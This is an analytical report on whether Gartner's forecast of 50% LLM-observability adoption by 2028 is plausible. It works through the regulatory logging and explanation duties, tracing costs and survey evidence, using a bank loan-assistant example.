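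The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because the GDPR sets no fixed retention period and its right to erasure has an exception for data that a company must keep by law. Once the six-month minimum applies to the bank, an applicant could not normally force it to delete a required log sooner. The harder decisions are what to log and what to keep after six months.

If a bank stores a model's reasoning text and it includes the remark that an applicant "seems financially unstable", that remark is probably her personal data, so she may be able to request a copy. The remark could also be wrong, or have played no part in the decision. A bank should not store this text for every applicant unless it can say what it will use the text for.

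A sensible compromise is for the bank to keep full traces for six months and a much smaller decision record for longer. The record would hold the data that mattered to the decision, the rule, the result and the officer's name. If the applicant complains within six months, the bank copies the full trace into her file before the trace expires. If she complains after eight months, she can still get the reasons, but the bank can no longer repeat her exact request.

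Bias testing raises a similar conflict, because the bank can't compare refusal rates between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which has extra protection under the GDPR. The Omnibus widened an exception that lets providers and deployers process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this part of the law permits such tests but does not require them.

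### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If the bank made the same loans in the United States, the applicant's main protection would be the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them.

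Telling an applicant that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards is not specific enough. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. Congress wrote the duty to give reasons into statute, so regulators could not remove it by withdrawing guidance about AI.

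For the April refusal, "insufficient income" would probably satisfy the American rule. It is the right factor, but the applicant would not learn that the bank had mistakenly used a €2,000 minimum. The European answer would give her that figure, and she could compare it with the €1,600 minimum then in force. European law is much more useful to her on this point, though neither system requires an analysis of the model.

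### American guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, which deals with the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty or misused model. The new text, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI. For the models it covers, interpretability measures and comparison with other models are two options for checking that a model is sound.

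The exclusion leaves the loan assistant outside the guidance, but regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or takes unsafe risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. It also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

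On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions by generative and agentic AI. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order. It bases the level of control on the possible consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can move money may therefore need stricter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

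Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider when it classifies a use. The law firm also says real-time observability may help a bank catch rare but harmful events as well as changes in average performance. The framework creates no new requirements, but it suggests what an examiner might ask about, which gives a bank some reason to prepare an answer.

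*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to include AI in routine bank examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so this material could reach many lenders too small for the federal guidance on model risk.

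### State laws on automated decisions

Companies must comply with California's detailed rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, including lending, in which technology replaces or largely replaces human judgment. Companies have to notify people in advance and explain the logic on request. But California's privacy law exempts personal data that the federal financial privacy law covers. Much of a bank's loan data therefore falls outside the rules, which matter more to employers and landlords than to this bank.

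Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As first enacted, it would have required companies to explain the main reasons for an adverse decision and the system's part in it, and to let the affected person correct the data and appeal. Governor Jared Polis asked for changes when he signed it, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording is therefore a poor guide to a lender's duties at the end of 2026, and the bank would need to check the current text before lending in Colorado.

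### A file for the applicant and the auditor

The applicant needs a short letter, and sending her the trace would not help. For the April refusal, the bank could write:

> Our AI system recommended refusing your loan, and a loan officer accepted its recommendation. The system compared your income of €1,750 a month with a minimum of €2,000. That minimum ended on 1 March, and the current minimum is €1,600. Your income meets it, so another loan officer is now reviewing your application. You can send us corrections or comments before she decides.

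This covers the system's role, the data, the rule and the change that would have altered the result. It also admits the error.

An auditor needs evidence that the letter is true and that the bank looked for other people affected by the same fault. The bank could organize the evidence as follows:

| Part of the file | What it shows | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, with the versions of the documents, instructions and model | What the assistant received and wrote | At least six months; longer if there is a dispute |
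| Old lending rules and instructions | What the text said in April | As long as any record that refers to them |
| Decision record and refusal letter | Which data and rule the bank used, and who decided | Until the applicant can no longer bring a claim; in the United States, at least 25 months for consumer credit |
| Repeat runs for the disputed refusal | Whether the old rule changed the result | With the decision record |
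| Technical documentation, including test reports and the monitoring plan | How the bank checked the assistant | Ten years after it goes into use |
| Weekly scores, alarms and repairs | Whether the bank noticed faults and fixed them | Long enough to cover the decisions they concern |
| Supplier's documentation and contract | What the bank knew about the model | With the technical documentation |

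The file should also contain the search for other wrongful refusals since 1 March and a record of what the bank did for each applicant. Without these, the file would show that the bank corrected one complaint, but not that it dealt with the 200 or so similar refusals a month.

### How much technical XAI the law requires

These laws require less than Gartner does, which wants a record of the model's reasoning steps. European law requires logs of relevant events and an understandable account of the decision. American law requires specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A bank can meet both sets of requirements without probes, attribution graphs or a stored chain of reasoning.

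Explanations still need to be accurate when an LLM makes the recommendation. The GDPR ruling refers to the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B's commentary to factors "actually considered". If the bank copies the model's stated reason into a letter without checking it, the letter may give a false reason. It is better to test the reason by repeating the request with a different income or rule, which also produces the kind of comparison that the GDPR ruling describes.

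The bank could make many reasons reliable more simply by using an ordinary program to apply fixed rules. The program could fetch the current minimum income, compare it with the applicant's and decide that part of the application, leaving the LLM to draft the letter. If the program refused someone for earning less than the minimum, that reason would be true because the program applies no other test at that step. The bank would still have to keep the rule up to date and check the letter. It would need the LLM's judgment, and evidence about that judgment, only for matters that a fixed rule can't settle.

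### What the dates mean for a forecast that ends in 2028

The deadline of 2 December 2027 falls 30 days before the forecast year begins, so companies with high-risk systems should have logging and monitoring in place by then. They will probably do most of the work during 2027. The second deadline, in August 2028, could still affect the count by the end of that year.

The guidance will arrive late, however. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but the Future of Privacy Forum lists the final version for August 2027. The monitoring guidance is due a month later, three months before the December deadline. Some companies may wait for both, while others may rush a system into service before December to use the exception for existing designs, which would add deployments without adding any legal duty to observe them.

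High-risk uses are also only part of the total. Suppose that one in ten generative AI deployments worldwide falls under the EU's high-risk rules and that none of these has observability yet. If all of them complied, the observed share would rise from 15% to 25%, half of Gartner's 50%. The other 25 percentage points would have to come from deployments that these rules do not cover. One in ten is a guess and may well be too high, since the Act has limited reach outside Europe and does not class most office assistants and coding tools as high-risk.

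## Estimating the cost and the reasons companies buy

The bank can buy software to observe its loan assistant for a few hundred dollars a month, but the people who use that software will cost it several thousand.

### A monthly budget for the loan assistant

The budget below covers a month with 100,000 requests. The storage price comes from Langfuse's *Pricing*, which counts each trace, each step in a trace and each score as one unit. A request with four steps uses five units, so the bank would send 500,000 units a month before adding any scores. The LLM judge price comes from LangChain's *Pricing*, which lists a ready-made evaluator at $0.015 per run. The assumed wages are $50 an hour for a reviewer and $100 an hour for an engineer who spends a day a week, or about 35 hours a month, on the assistant.

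| Item | Basis | Judging every answer | Judging one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing traces | Langfuse's Pro plan | $239 | $232 |
| LLM judge | $0.015 per answer | $1,500 | $150 |
| Human review | 200 answers at six minutes each, or 20 hours | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Engineering | 35 hours | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Total | | $6,239 | $4,882 |

The engineer's wages are the largest cost in both versions, making up 72% of the total if the bank judges every answer and 92% if it judges one in ten. They would still be the largest if the engineer worked half as many hours. Storage accounts for 4% or 5%.

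The engineer's hours cover keeping the tracing code working, adding test cases, looking into alarms and repeating disputed requests. Setting up the system and calibrating the judge would cost extra. Labelling 456 correct answers at six minutes each takes about 46 hours, or $2,300, for each new model.

Judging every answer costs $1,500, but reading the flagged answers costs far more. The judge in the earlier example flags 8% of answers, and reading all 8,000 flags would take 800 hours, the work of about five full-time employees, and cost $40,000. The reviewers would find 3,188 wrong answers at about $12.50 each, which may be a good price if each one is a wrongly refused loan. If nobody will read the flags, the bank has little reason to judge more than one answer in ten, which still produces over 2,000 scores a week, twice as many as the bank needs for its weekly quality chart.

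The 200 human reviews are a bare minimum. At the earlier error rate of 3.75%, they give a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Using the earlier example's sample of 500 would cost $2,500 and reduce the margin to 1.7 points.

### Prices that are hard to compare

Langfuse's cheaper plan, Core, costs $29 a month but shows only the last 90 days of data. The Pro plan costs $199, shows three years and lets a customer delete old data on a schedule, so it suits a bank that has to keep its logs for six months and then delete most of them. If the bank also wants audit logs, it needs the Enterprise plan, which Costbench (2026) lists at $2,499. That would raise the total from $6,239 to about $8,500.

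LangSmith, LangChain's product, charges per trace, however many steps the trace has. *LangSmith pricing at a glance (June 2026)* (2026), a guide on another vendor's site, gives the price as $2.50 per 1,000 traces with short retention and $5 with long retention, but Langfuse, a competitor, lists LangSmith's prices as $5 and $7.50. With long retention, the bank would pay about $475 or $700 a month, depending on which source is right, plus $39 for each user. LangSmith keeps these traces for 180 days, a few days less than six months, so the bank would also have to export them.

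Charging per trace favours agents that take many steps. At Langfuse's rate of $8 per 100,000 units, LangSmith is cheaper only for requests that use more than roughly 60 or 90 units, depending on which LangSmith price is right. Langfuse advertises that it costs less than LangSmith, Braintrust, Arize and Datadog on a "representative workload", but a vendor can choose a workload that suits its own pricing. The bank should therefore enter its own numbers in the spreadsheet that Langfuse publishes for customers.

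Datadog starts at $160 a month, which includes 100,000 LLM spans. If only model calls count as LLM spans, the bank uses exactly that many, so a single retry would put it over the limit.

The judge's price is also approximate. LangChain offers the $0.015 evaluator only in the United States, as a public test version, so a European bank would have to run its own judge. If that judge read 4,000 tokens and wrote 200 per answer, judging 100,000 answers would cost $500 with a model priced at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. With a model five times as expensive, it would cost $2,500.

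Optional features can cost more than the rest of the bill. LangSmith's Engine, which looks for faults in traces and proposes repairs, runs every six hours unless an administrator turns it off. LangChain estimates that each run costs about $7 to $45. Over a 30-day month, that comes to about $840 to $5,400.

### How the budget compares with the cost of the model

In the April trace, the loan assistant read 3,200 tokens and wrote 240. If that trace is typical, the assistant reads 320 million tokens a month and writes 24 million. Assuming prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the model calls cost $2,200 a month. The observability budget is 2.2 times that amount if the bank judges one answer in ten, and 2.8 times if it judges them all. With a model at a fifth of the price, those multiples would be 11 and 14.

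This ratio falls quickly as an application grows, because the staff costs do not have to grow with it:

| | 100,000 requests a month | 10 million requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $2,200 | $220,000 |
| Storing traces | $232 | $3,561 |
| Judging one answer in ten | $150 | $15,000 |
| Review and engineering | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Observability as a share of model cost | 222% | 10% |

Keeping the staff hours the same is optimistic, since a larger application would probably have more faults to investigate. But even with ten times the staff cost, observability would come to 29% of the model cost. It is therefore plausible that observability costs half as much as the model for a small application, but much less so for the large ones that account for most spending. This is another reason to read Gartner's 50% as a share of deployments.

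Model calls are also getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the bank kept the same quality and its suppliers passed on the whole saving, its $2,200 of model calls would cost about $170 a year later. Its staff would cost as much as before, so the bank would spend only slightly less on observability, and that spending would go from 2.2 times the cost of the calls to about 28 times.

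Many companies will instead use the saving to buy better models or give their agents longer tasks. Trace storage may not get cheaper either. LangSmith's basic rate had risen from $0.50 to $2.50 per 1,000 traces by June 2026, according to *LangSmith pricing at a glance*.

### Explainability as a reason to buy

In March, Gartner wrote that the growing importance of explainable AI would drive investment in LLM observability. In May, Gartner's Padraig Byrne attributed the growing use of specialized tools to "executive concern over risk management in complex AI models and agentic AI". He also said hidden decision-making makes AI hard to explain or trust, so the two accounts overlap, but in his, explainability is only part of a broader concern about risk.

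Buyers' answers are closer to the May version. According to Young, the three strongest drivers of demand for observability in New Relic's 2026 survey were the adoption of AI applications, pressure over security and governance, and the rise of agents. In New Relic's *Retail and eCommerce Observability Forecast 2025 Report* (2025), 50% of retail respondents named the adoption of AI, 37% named security, governance, risk and compliance, and 32% named cost management. Explainability was not among the six most common answers, but some respondents may have counted it under governance, and the survey couldn't show demand for it if it wasn't one of the options.

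Some of the demand AI creates for observability has nothing to do with LLM applications. Two out of three organizations told New Relic that AI writes or substantially rewrites more than half of their code each week, and 83% of leaders agreed that this makes reliable observability more important. That code may run an ordinary web shop with no language model in it. In Grafana Labs' survey of 300 IT decision-makers, 60% of teams attributed higher observability spending partly to AI helping developers produce more software that has to be monitored.

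Another Grafana Labs figure does not support Gartner's forecast, because it concerns only AI inside observability products. In Grafana Labs' larger survey of engineers and technology leaders, 95% said it was important that such AI tools explain their reasoning, for example by showing sources, query logic or confidence levels. That 95% includes those who chose "somewhat important". An engineer may want such a tool to show its database query without caring whether a bank can explain a refused loan.

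A more relevant survey question from Dimensional Research found that 25% of companies used observability data for AI model accountability, while 61% used it to respond to security incidents and 40% to create and check audit trails. Accountability is broader than explainability, so the share using the data to explain a model's decisions is probably below 25%. It is still a real use, and it could grow when the EU's high-risk rules begin to apply.

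The bank's budget is similar, with most of the money going on finding and fixing bad answers. Suppose ten applicants a month dispute a refusal, and the engineer spends half an hour on each, running the request 20 times with the suspect document and 20 times without it. That takes five of the 35 engineering hours and about $9 in model calls. Even if the whole cost of storing traces is included, explaining decisions would account for about 12% of the $6,239.

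Gartner's causal claim is therefore weak if explainability means explaining individual decisions. The claim is more plausible if explainability means any way to find out what a model did and whether to trust it. But under that definition, almost every purchase of LLM observability would count as driven by explainability, so no survey of buyers could contradict the claim.

### Budgets under scrutiny

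Cost matters more to buyers than AI features do. Grafana Labs (2026) let respondents name up to three main criteria for choosing an observability tool, and 65% named cost, 49% named ease of use, and only 15% named AI capabilities. Cost was the top criterion for the third year in a row.

Most companies in Dimensional Research's survey for Elastic wanted to get more from the money they already spend:

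| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Approach to investing in observability | 17% a growth area that requires new investment; 70% looking for efficiencies; 13% a candidate for cost cutting |
| Scrutiny of costs by leadership | 54% increasing; 29% unchanged; 18% decreasing |
| Unexpected costs or overages | 11% frequently; 56% occasionally; 30% rarely; 3% never |

Dimensional Research reports that 67% of respondents "regularly" experience unexpected costs. The word "regularly" overstates the result, because the figure combines the first two answers, one of which was "occasionally". Among companies with more than 20,000 employees, 18% frequently had unexpected costs, compared with 4% of those with 500 to 1,000.

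The ways companies save money on observability could directly lower the share of deployments they observe, which is the figure Gartner forecasts. Of the companies surveyed, 42% limited observability to critical environments, and 41% used cheaper or free tools for less important ones. A bank that limited observability to critical environments would observe its loan assistant but not an internal tool for summarizing meetings. If most generative AI deployments are minor tools like that one, this practice alone could keep the observed share below 50%.

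In Grafana Labs' survey of decision-makers, 78% had increased their observability spending in the past year and 73% expected to do so again. The most common reason, at 61%, was adding new products, but 49% also cited vendors' price increases, which raise spending without adding any monitoring. These results don't necessarily contradict Elastic's, because a manager can look for efficiencies and still receive a larger bill, and the two surveys reached different people about a year apart.

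Mann (2026) warns in *Your AI agents are generating data you can’t afford to monitor* that telemetry from agents could overwhelm budgets. クラウド Watch's *AI時代の運用は「予測不能な挙動」と「コスト増」が課題、シスコがSplunk調査レポートから4つの戦略を提言* (2026), which covers a survey by Cisco's Splunk, names rising costs and unpredictable behavior as the main problems in running systems in the AI era. Storage is a minor worry for the loan assistant, since Langfuse would charge about $560 a month even if each request took 50 steps instead of four. Cost is a greater risk for applications with millions of requests and for companies that pay an LLM to judge every step.

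### Specialists and the companies buying them

Specialist firms such as LangChain, Langfuse, Arize and Braintrust built their products for the people who develop AI applications. General monitoring companies, including Datadog, Dynatrace, New Relic and Splunk, already sell to operations staff, whom Gartner expects to make up a growing share of users. Datadog's *Agent Observability* offers evaluators, human review and LLM traces in the platform that a customer's operations staff already use, so an engineer can trace a model's bad answer to a slow database without switching products.

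Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google have another advantage because they can include tracing and evaluation in the platforms where customers build their applications. Model suppliers can do the same, as OpenAI did with tracing in the agent-building toolkit it released in March 2025. Built-in tools are convenient for a company that uses one supplier, but less so for the many that use several models and need to compare answers across suppliers.

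The general companies have begun to buy the specialists. On 13 August 2026, Dynatrace (2026) announced that it would buy Arize for $915 million, about $815 million of it in cash. Daws (2026) reported on 2 October that the purchase was complete. Dynatrace expects the deal to reduce its operating margin by about 1.75 percentage points in its 2027 fiscal year, so it bought Arize for future growth.

Dynatrace gave accuracy, reliability and cost as reasons customers need AI observability, but did not mention explainability. In its study of 919 people leading work on AI agents, 51% named the difficulty of managing and monitoring agents at scale as a top barrier to production. This supports Gartner's claim that poor visibility holds AI projects back, though Dynatrace has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells observability tools.

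In the announcement, Dynatrace also cites a projection that the AI observability market will exceed $10 billion by 2030. Dynatrace is spending $915 million to enter this market, so it has good reason to quote a large number, yet the projection is well under half of the $26 billion that Gartner's forecast would require in 2028 if it refers to spending.

Acquirers and investors have also put money into other observability companies. In April 2026, Dynatrace (2026) agreed to buy Bindplane, whose software filters and routes telemetry and can reduce the cost of taking it in. The database company ClickHouse announced in January 2026 that it had acquired Langfuse. LangChain announced in October 2025 that it had raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Arize raised $70 million in February 2025. Investors evidently expect companies to pay for LLM observability, but these sums don't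 measure how many deployments have it.

Young reports that half of organizations would prefer a single platform, but that the average number of observability tools is rising from about four to five, probably because companies are adding narrow products for AI. In *Observability shifts as AI agents reshape operations* (Weston, 2026), executives from Dynatrace and Arize explain why they expect monitoring and AI evaluation to merge. If they are right, companies will buy some of those extra tools as part of larger contracts over the next few years.

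### More use without more investment

A company can observe an application without buying anything new. Langfuse is open source, so customers can run it free on their own servers. Its free online plan includes 50,000 units a month, enough for 10,000 requests like the loan assistant's, but shows only 30 days of data and allows two users. Aparna Dhinakaran, a co-founder of Arize, told Weston's publication that more than 4,000 enterprises use Phoenix, Arize's open-source product. Some of them may also pay for Arize's commercial version, but the rest would not appear in licence revenue because Phoenix itself generates none.

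Bundling has a similar effect. The company in the earlier example has 20 generative AI applications and observes three of them with a product it pays for. If its cloud provider and its existing monitoring vendor add LLM tracing to their contracts at no extra charge, and the company turns it on for seven more applications, it will observe ten of the 20. That matches Gartner's 50% without any increase in the company's spending on observability products.

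Free software saves little if the company still does the rest of the work. If free software replaced the Langfuse plan in the bank's budget, the bank would save $239 of its $6,239 and might spend more than that running the servers. A company that turns on free tracing without giving anyone time to read the traces meets the looser definition of observability at almost no cost, but it will learn very little about its LLM's answers.

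## Deciding in 2028 whether the forecast came true

Gartner hasn't said whether a company counts towards its 50% if it has free tracing that nobody reads. Anyone who wants to score the forecast fairly should decide such cases now, before the results can influence the decision.

### A rule for scoring the forecast

| Choice | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each generative AI application counts once | Gartner wrote "deployments", and half of all spending would be an implausible amount |
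| Which deployments count | Applications with real users that the organization built itself | The organization decides whether to observe these |
| Least observability | Full traces, with quality scores for at least a sample of answers | Gartner's definition includes checks for hallucinations and bias |
| Investment | Paid software, free software or staff time | Gartner sets no minimum |
| Date | 31 December 2028 | Gartner has used "by 2026" to mean the end of 2026 |
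| Data | A survey that asks organizations how many applications they run and how many of them qualify | A share of respondents is not a share of deployments |

The forecast comes true if at least half of the applications qualify. The bank's loan assistant would qualify, because the bank traces every request and an LLM judge scores one answer in ten. The count would exclude an office assistant that the bank bought from a software supplier.

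Counting each application once gives a tool for summarizing meetings the same weight as the loan assistant. Suppose a company has one busy chatbot that handles 90% of its requests and nine small tools that handle the rest. If the company observes only the chatbot, its coverage is 10% by applications and 90% by requests. Counting requests would better measure how many answers someone checks, but "deployments" is hard to read as "requests".

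The data for a score based on spending would also be difficult to collect. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people between January and April and found that roughly 11% of organizations did not know what their function spent on AI in 2025. The share that does not know what it spent on observing AI is likely higher.

An earlier Gartner forecast supports scoring this one at the end of 2028. Gartner (2025) forecast in August that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific AI agents "by 2026", the wording preserved in Al Bawaba's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprise Apps Will Feature Task-Specific AI Agents* (2025). On 5 September Gartner changed the opening sentence to "by the end of 2026" but left "by 2026" in the headline, so it evidently treats the two as the same. One example doesn't prove that Gartner's analysts always mean the end of the year, so a careful scorer would also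 report the share at the start of 2028.

### How the verdict changes with each choice

The next table uses invented results for a world in which organizations built 60% of their applications and bought 40%.

| Least observability | Built, January 2028 | Built, December 2028 | All, January 2028 | All, December 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any log of prompts and answers | 80% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Full traces | 55% | 70% | 35% | 46% |
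| Full traces and scored answers | 35% | 55% | 21% | 35% |

Gartner's forecast would be right in seven of the twelve cells and wrong in five, even though companies did the same things in all twelve. If any log is enough, the forecast comes true on every reading. If someone also has to score the answers, it comes true only for applications that companies built themselves, and only with a year-end deadline.

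LangChain's survey of late 2025 shows the same problem. Most respondents with agents in production had full tracing, but fewer than half scored answers in live use. By either of the looser standards, the builders in that survey had passed 50% before Gartner published its forecast.

The starting figure therefore has to use the same definition as the result. If 40% of deployments already met a loose standard in early 2026, a result of 50% in 2028 would match Gartner's target but not the steep rise it predicted. Nobody can now properly measure the share for March 2026, but a survey in early 2027 would at least give a later survey a baseline.

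### What the survey would have to measure

Each organization would report two numbers. The scorer would total each number across all organizations, then divide one total by the other. Averaging the organizations' percentages instead would give a company with one application as much influence as a company with 50.

Suppose the survey reaches 400 organizations with five applications each. If the 2,000 applications were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.2 percentage points. But applications in the same company share staff and tools. If every company observed either all of its applications or none, the survey would contain only 400 independent answers, and the margin would be 4.9 points. A result of 47% or 53% could then be too close to 50% to show whether the forecast came true.

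Organizations can report only the applications they know about. In May, Gartner advised companies to plan for detecting "shadow IT", technology that employees use without approval. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 19% of 589 people surveyed in late 2024 used AI tools their employer had not sanctioned. The scoring rule leaves out most such tools because the organization didn't build them. A scorer trying to count every deployment would miss many and would probably overstate the observed share.

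### The growth the forecast needs

Adoption of a new technology tends to start slowly, speed up, and slow down again when few non-users are left. Percentage points are a poor measure of speed on such an S-shaped curve, because the same nine points take much longer to gain near the bottom, from 5% to 14%, than in the middle, from 45% to 54%. Log-odds handle this better. For a share *p*,

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

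At 15%, there are 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176 observed deployments for every unobserved one, and the natural log of that ratio, called the log-odds, is −1.73. At 50%, the ratio is 1 and the log-odds are zero, so the log-odds must rise by 1.73 for the forecast to come true. On the logistic curve, the simplest S-shaped curve, log-odds rise by the same amount every year.

The start of 2028 is 1.76 years after 30 March 2026, and the end is 2.76 years after. The required rise is 0.99 a year for the earlier deadline and 0.63 for the later one. If the 15% dates from Gartner's paid report in mid-January, the required rises are slightly smaller, at 0.88 and 0.59.

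Three pairs of surveys give a rough idea of what counts as fast growth in adoption. Grafana Labs found that use of LLM observability in production rose from 5% to 14% of respondents in a year, an increase of 1.13 in log-odds. New Relic's figure for AI monitoring rose from 42% to 54%, which is 12 percentage points but only 0.48 in log-odds. S&P Global found that, among organizations investing in AI, the share using generative AI rose from 41% in late 2023 to 60% in late 2024, an increase of 0.77 in log-odds. The table applies each rate to Gartner's 15%.

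| Source of the rate | Rise in log-odds per year | Share at the start of 2028 | Share at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Relic, AI monitoring | 0.48 | 29% | 40% |
| Needed for the later deadline | 0.63 | 35% | 50% |
| S&P Global, generative AI itself | 0.77 | 41% | 60% |
| Needed for the earlier deadline | 0.99 | 50% | 73% |
| Grafana Labs, LLM observability | 1.13 | 56% | 80% |

Gartner's forecast is ambitious if the earlier deadline applies, because LLM observability would have to spread faster than generative AI did in 2024 to reach 50%. With the later deadline, observability could spread more slowly than that and still reach 50%, which makes the forecast fairly ordinary.

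These rates are weak evidence because each comes from two surveys with different respondents. Suppose 30% of companies that build AI applications use LLM observability, compared with 2% of other companies. If builders rose from 11% to 18% of Grafana Labs' respondents, the share of respondents using LLM observability would rise from 5% to 7% even if no company changed what it does. If the earlier survey had also included 18% builders, the yearly rise would have been 0.77 instead of 1.13, and the projection for the start of 2028 would have been 41% instead of 56%.

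Two data points also can't show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down. New Relic's 2026 results don't add a third, because the published figures cover agent monitoring. All three series count organizations or respondents, whose share can rise faster than the share of deployments.

### The forecast about AI agents

Gartner's August 2025 forecast on agents required much faster growth than its forecast on observability. Gartner predicted that the share of enterprise applications with agents would rise from less than 5% to 40% in 16 months. Even starting from 5%, that is a rise in log-odds of about 1.9 a year.

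The deadline is 31 December 2026, and the public evidence doesn't measure the share of software products that include AI agents. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that only 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents. That figure doesn't show that the forecast failed, because software suppliers could add agents to 40% of their products while most customers leave them switched off.

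The definition of an agent matters at least as much. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025, 75% were piloting or deploying some form of AI agent, or had already deployed one. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. A scorer could therefore use the same survey to support different verdicts, depending on the definition chosen.

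Gartner's wording makes this worse. The revised release opens with a flat 40%, but a later paragraph has "up to 40%", which a result of 6% would satisfy. Gartner also changed its claim that agents "will drive" approximately 30% of enterprise application software revenue by 2035 to say that they "could" in a best case. Because Gartner can correct a release after publishing it, anyone who plans to score the observability forecast should save a copy of the March text.

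ClawBeat's *Agentic AI* (2026), an aggregator's summary of a Computerworld article, attributes to Gartner a forecast that 33% of enterprise applications will include agentic AI by 2028. That is a lower share than the 40% forecast for 2026, despite the later date. The two forecasts may use different definitions, but a firm that publishes both is more likely to have a correct one to cite.

The marketing site Digital Applied is a less reliable source. Its March article *80% Enterprise Apps Will Embed AI Agents* (2026) attributed to Gartner a forecast of 80% by the end of 2026. Another page on the site presents 80% as the share Gartner found in applications shipped or updated in the first quarter. Neither matches the 40% in Gartner's own release, and the 80% is not usable as an outcome without the Gartner document behind it.

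### The forecast about abandoned projects

In July 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a proof of concept, a small trial of whether an idea works. That forecast very probably came true, since Gartner's undated page *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* puts the share at 50% or more "by the end of last year".

Gartner gives no sample or method for the 50%. It cites an analysis of hundreds of implementations, but only as the source for its list of reasons why projects fail. The sentence with the 50% also repeats the four causes from the 2024 forecast, including the phrase "unclear business value". If Gartner announces in 2029 that LLM observability reached 50%, readers should ask for the survey question and the number of respondents before accepting the figure.

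Better evidence comes from S&P Global, which surveyed 1,006 people in October and November 2024 and found that the average organization scrapped 46% of its AI projects between proof of concept and production. The question covered all AI, so the share for generative AI may have been different. But that share could be well below 46% and still reach the 30% that Gartner forecast.

It was also an easy forecast to get right. A Gartner (2022) survey, done before ChatGPT was released, found that 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production, so 46% did not. Two years later, Gartner predicted a failure rate of at least 30% for a newer and less familiar kind of AI. Assuming no change from the survey would have given a forecast of 46%, which is much closer to the later figures.

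The words "at least" also helped, but they are missing from the headline, where the forecast is simply 30%. An outcome of 50% would miss the headline figure by 20 points but count as a success under the text. The observability forecast doesn't include "at least". If a scorer reads "to 50%" as a level to reach, a result of 80% would presumably count as a success, though it would show that Gartner had badly underestimated the growth.

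In the March release, Gartner also expected the market for generative AI models to exceed $25 billion in 2026, which can soon be checked. Its November estimate was $28 billion, but Gartner produces both figures, and a quarter of the year had already passed when it made the forecast.

These few cases suggest that the percentages in Gartner's releases can be far from the outcome even when the direction is right. They can't give a hit rate, which would require checking every forecast Gartner made for a given year, including the forgotten ones. None of the cases concerns explainable AI.

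### What researchers found about the hype cycle

Academics have looked more closely at a different Gartner product, the hype cycle. This chart, introduced in 1995, shows expectations of a new technology rising to a peak, collapsing into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovering as people find practical uses. Gartner places each technology on the curve, and in 2026 it put agentic AI at the peak.

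There is little evidence for the curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found that researchers had hardly managed to verify it by experiment. It also showed that a very simple mathematical model can produce similar curves where science is the main source of a new technology. The shape is therefore possible, but that doesn't mean most technologies follow it. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still found few studies that had systematically tested the hype cycle with real-time data.

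*Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and concluded that patterns of hype "vary a lot". If so, knowing that a technology is at its peak does little to help predict when, or whether, it will recover.

The investor Icon Ventures checked the placements, and its *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says the predictions held up "Not that well". In the analysis behind it, which the critic David Gerard quotes, Michael Mullany argues that the median technology does not follow the curve. He thinks people believe in the curve because they misremember old predictions and more easily recall the technologies that succeeded.

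A poor record on the hype cycle would not show that the 50% figure is wrong, since an analyst can misjudge enthusiasm for a technology and still estimate its adoption well. Technology forecasts can be accurate. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes a review of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in other fields.

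### Who gains from a high number

Gartner sells to the companies that buy observability software and to the companies that make it. In the March release, it calls itself a partner to senior executives and "technology providers". On its website, it invites suppliers to exhibit at its conferences and offers to help them "Win the AI Vendor Race". Gartner also draws on conversations with suppliers, as well as clients, when it researches its hype cycles.

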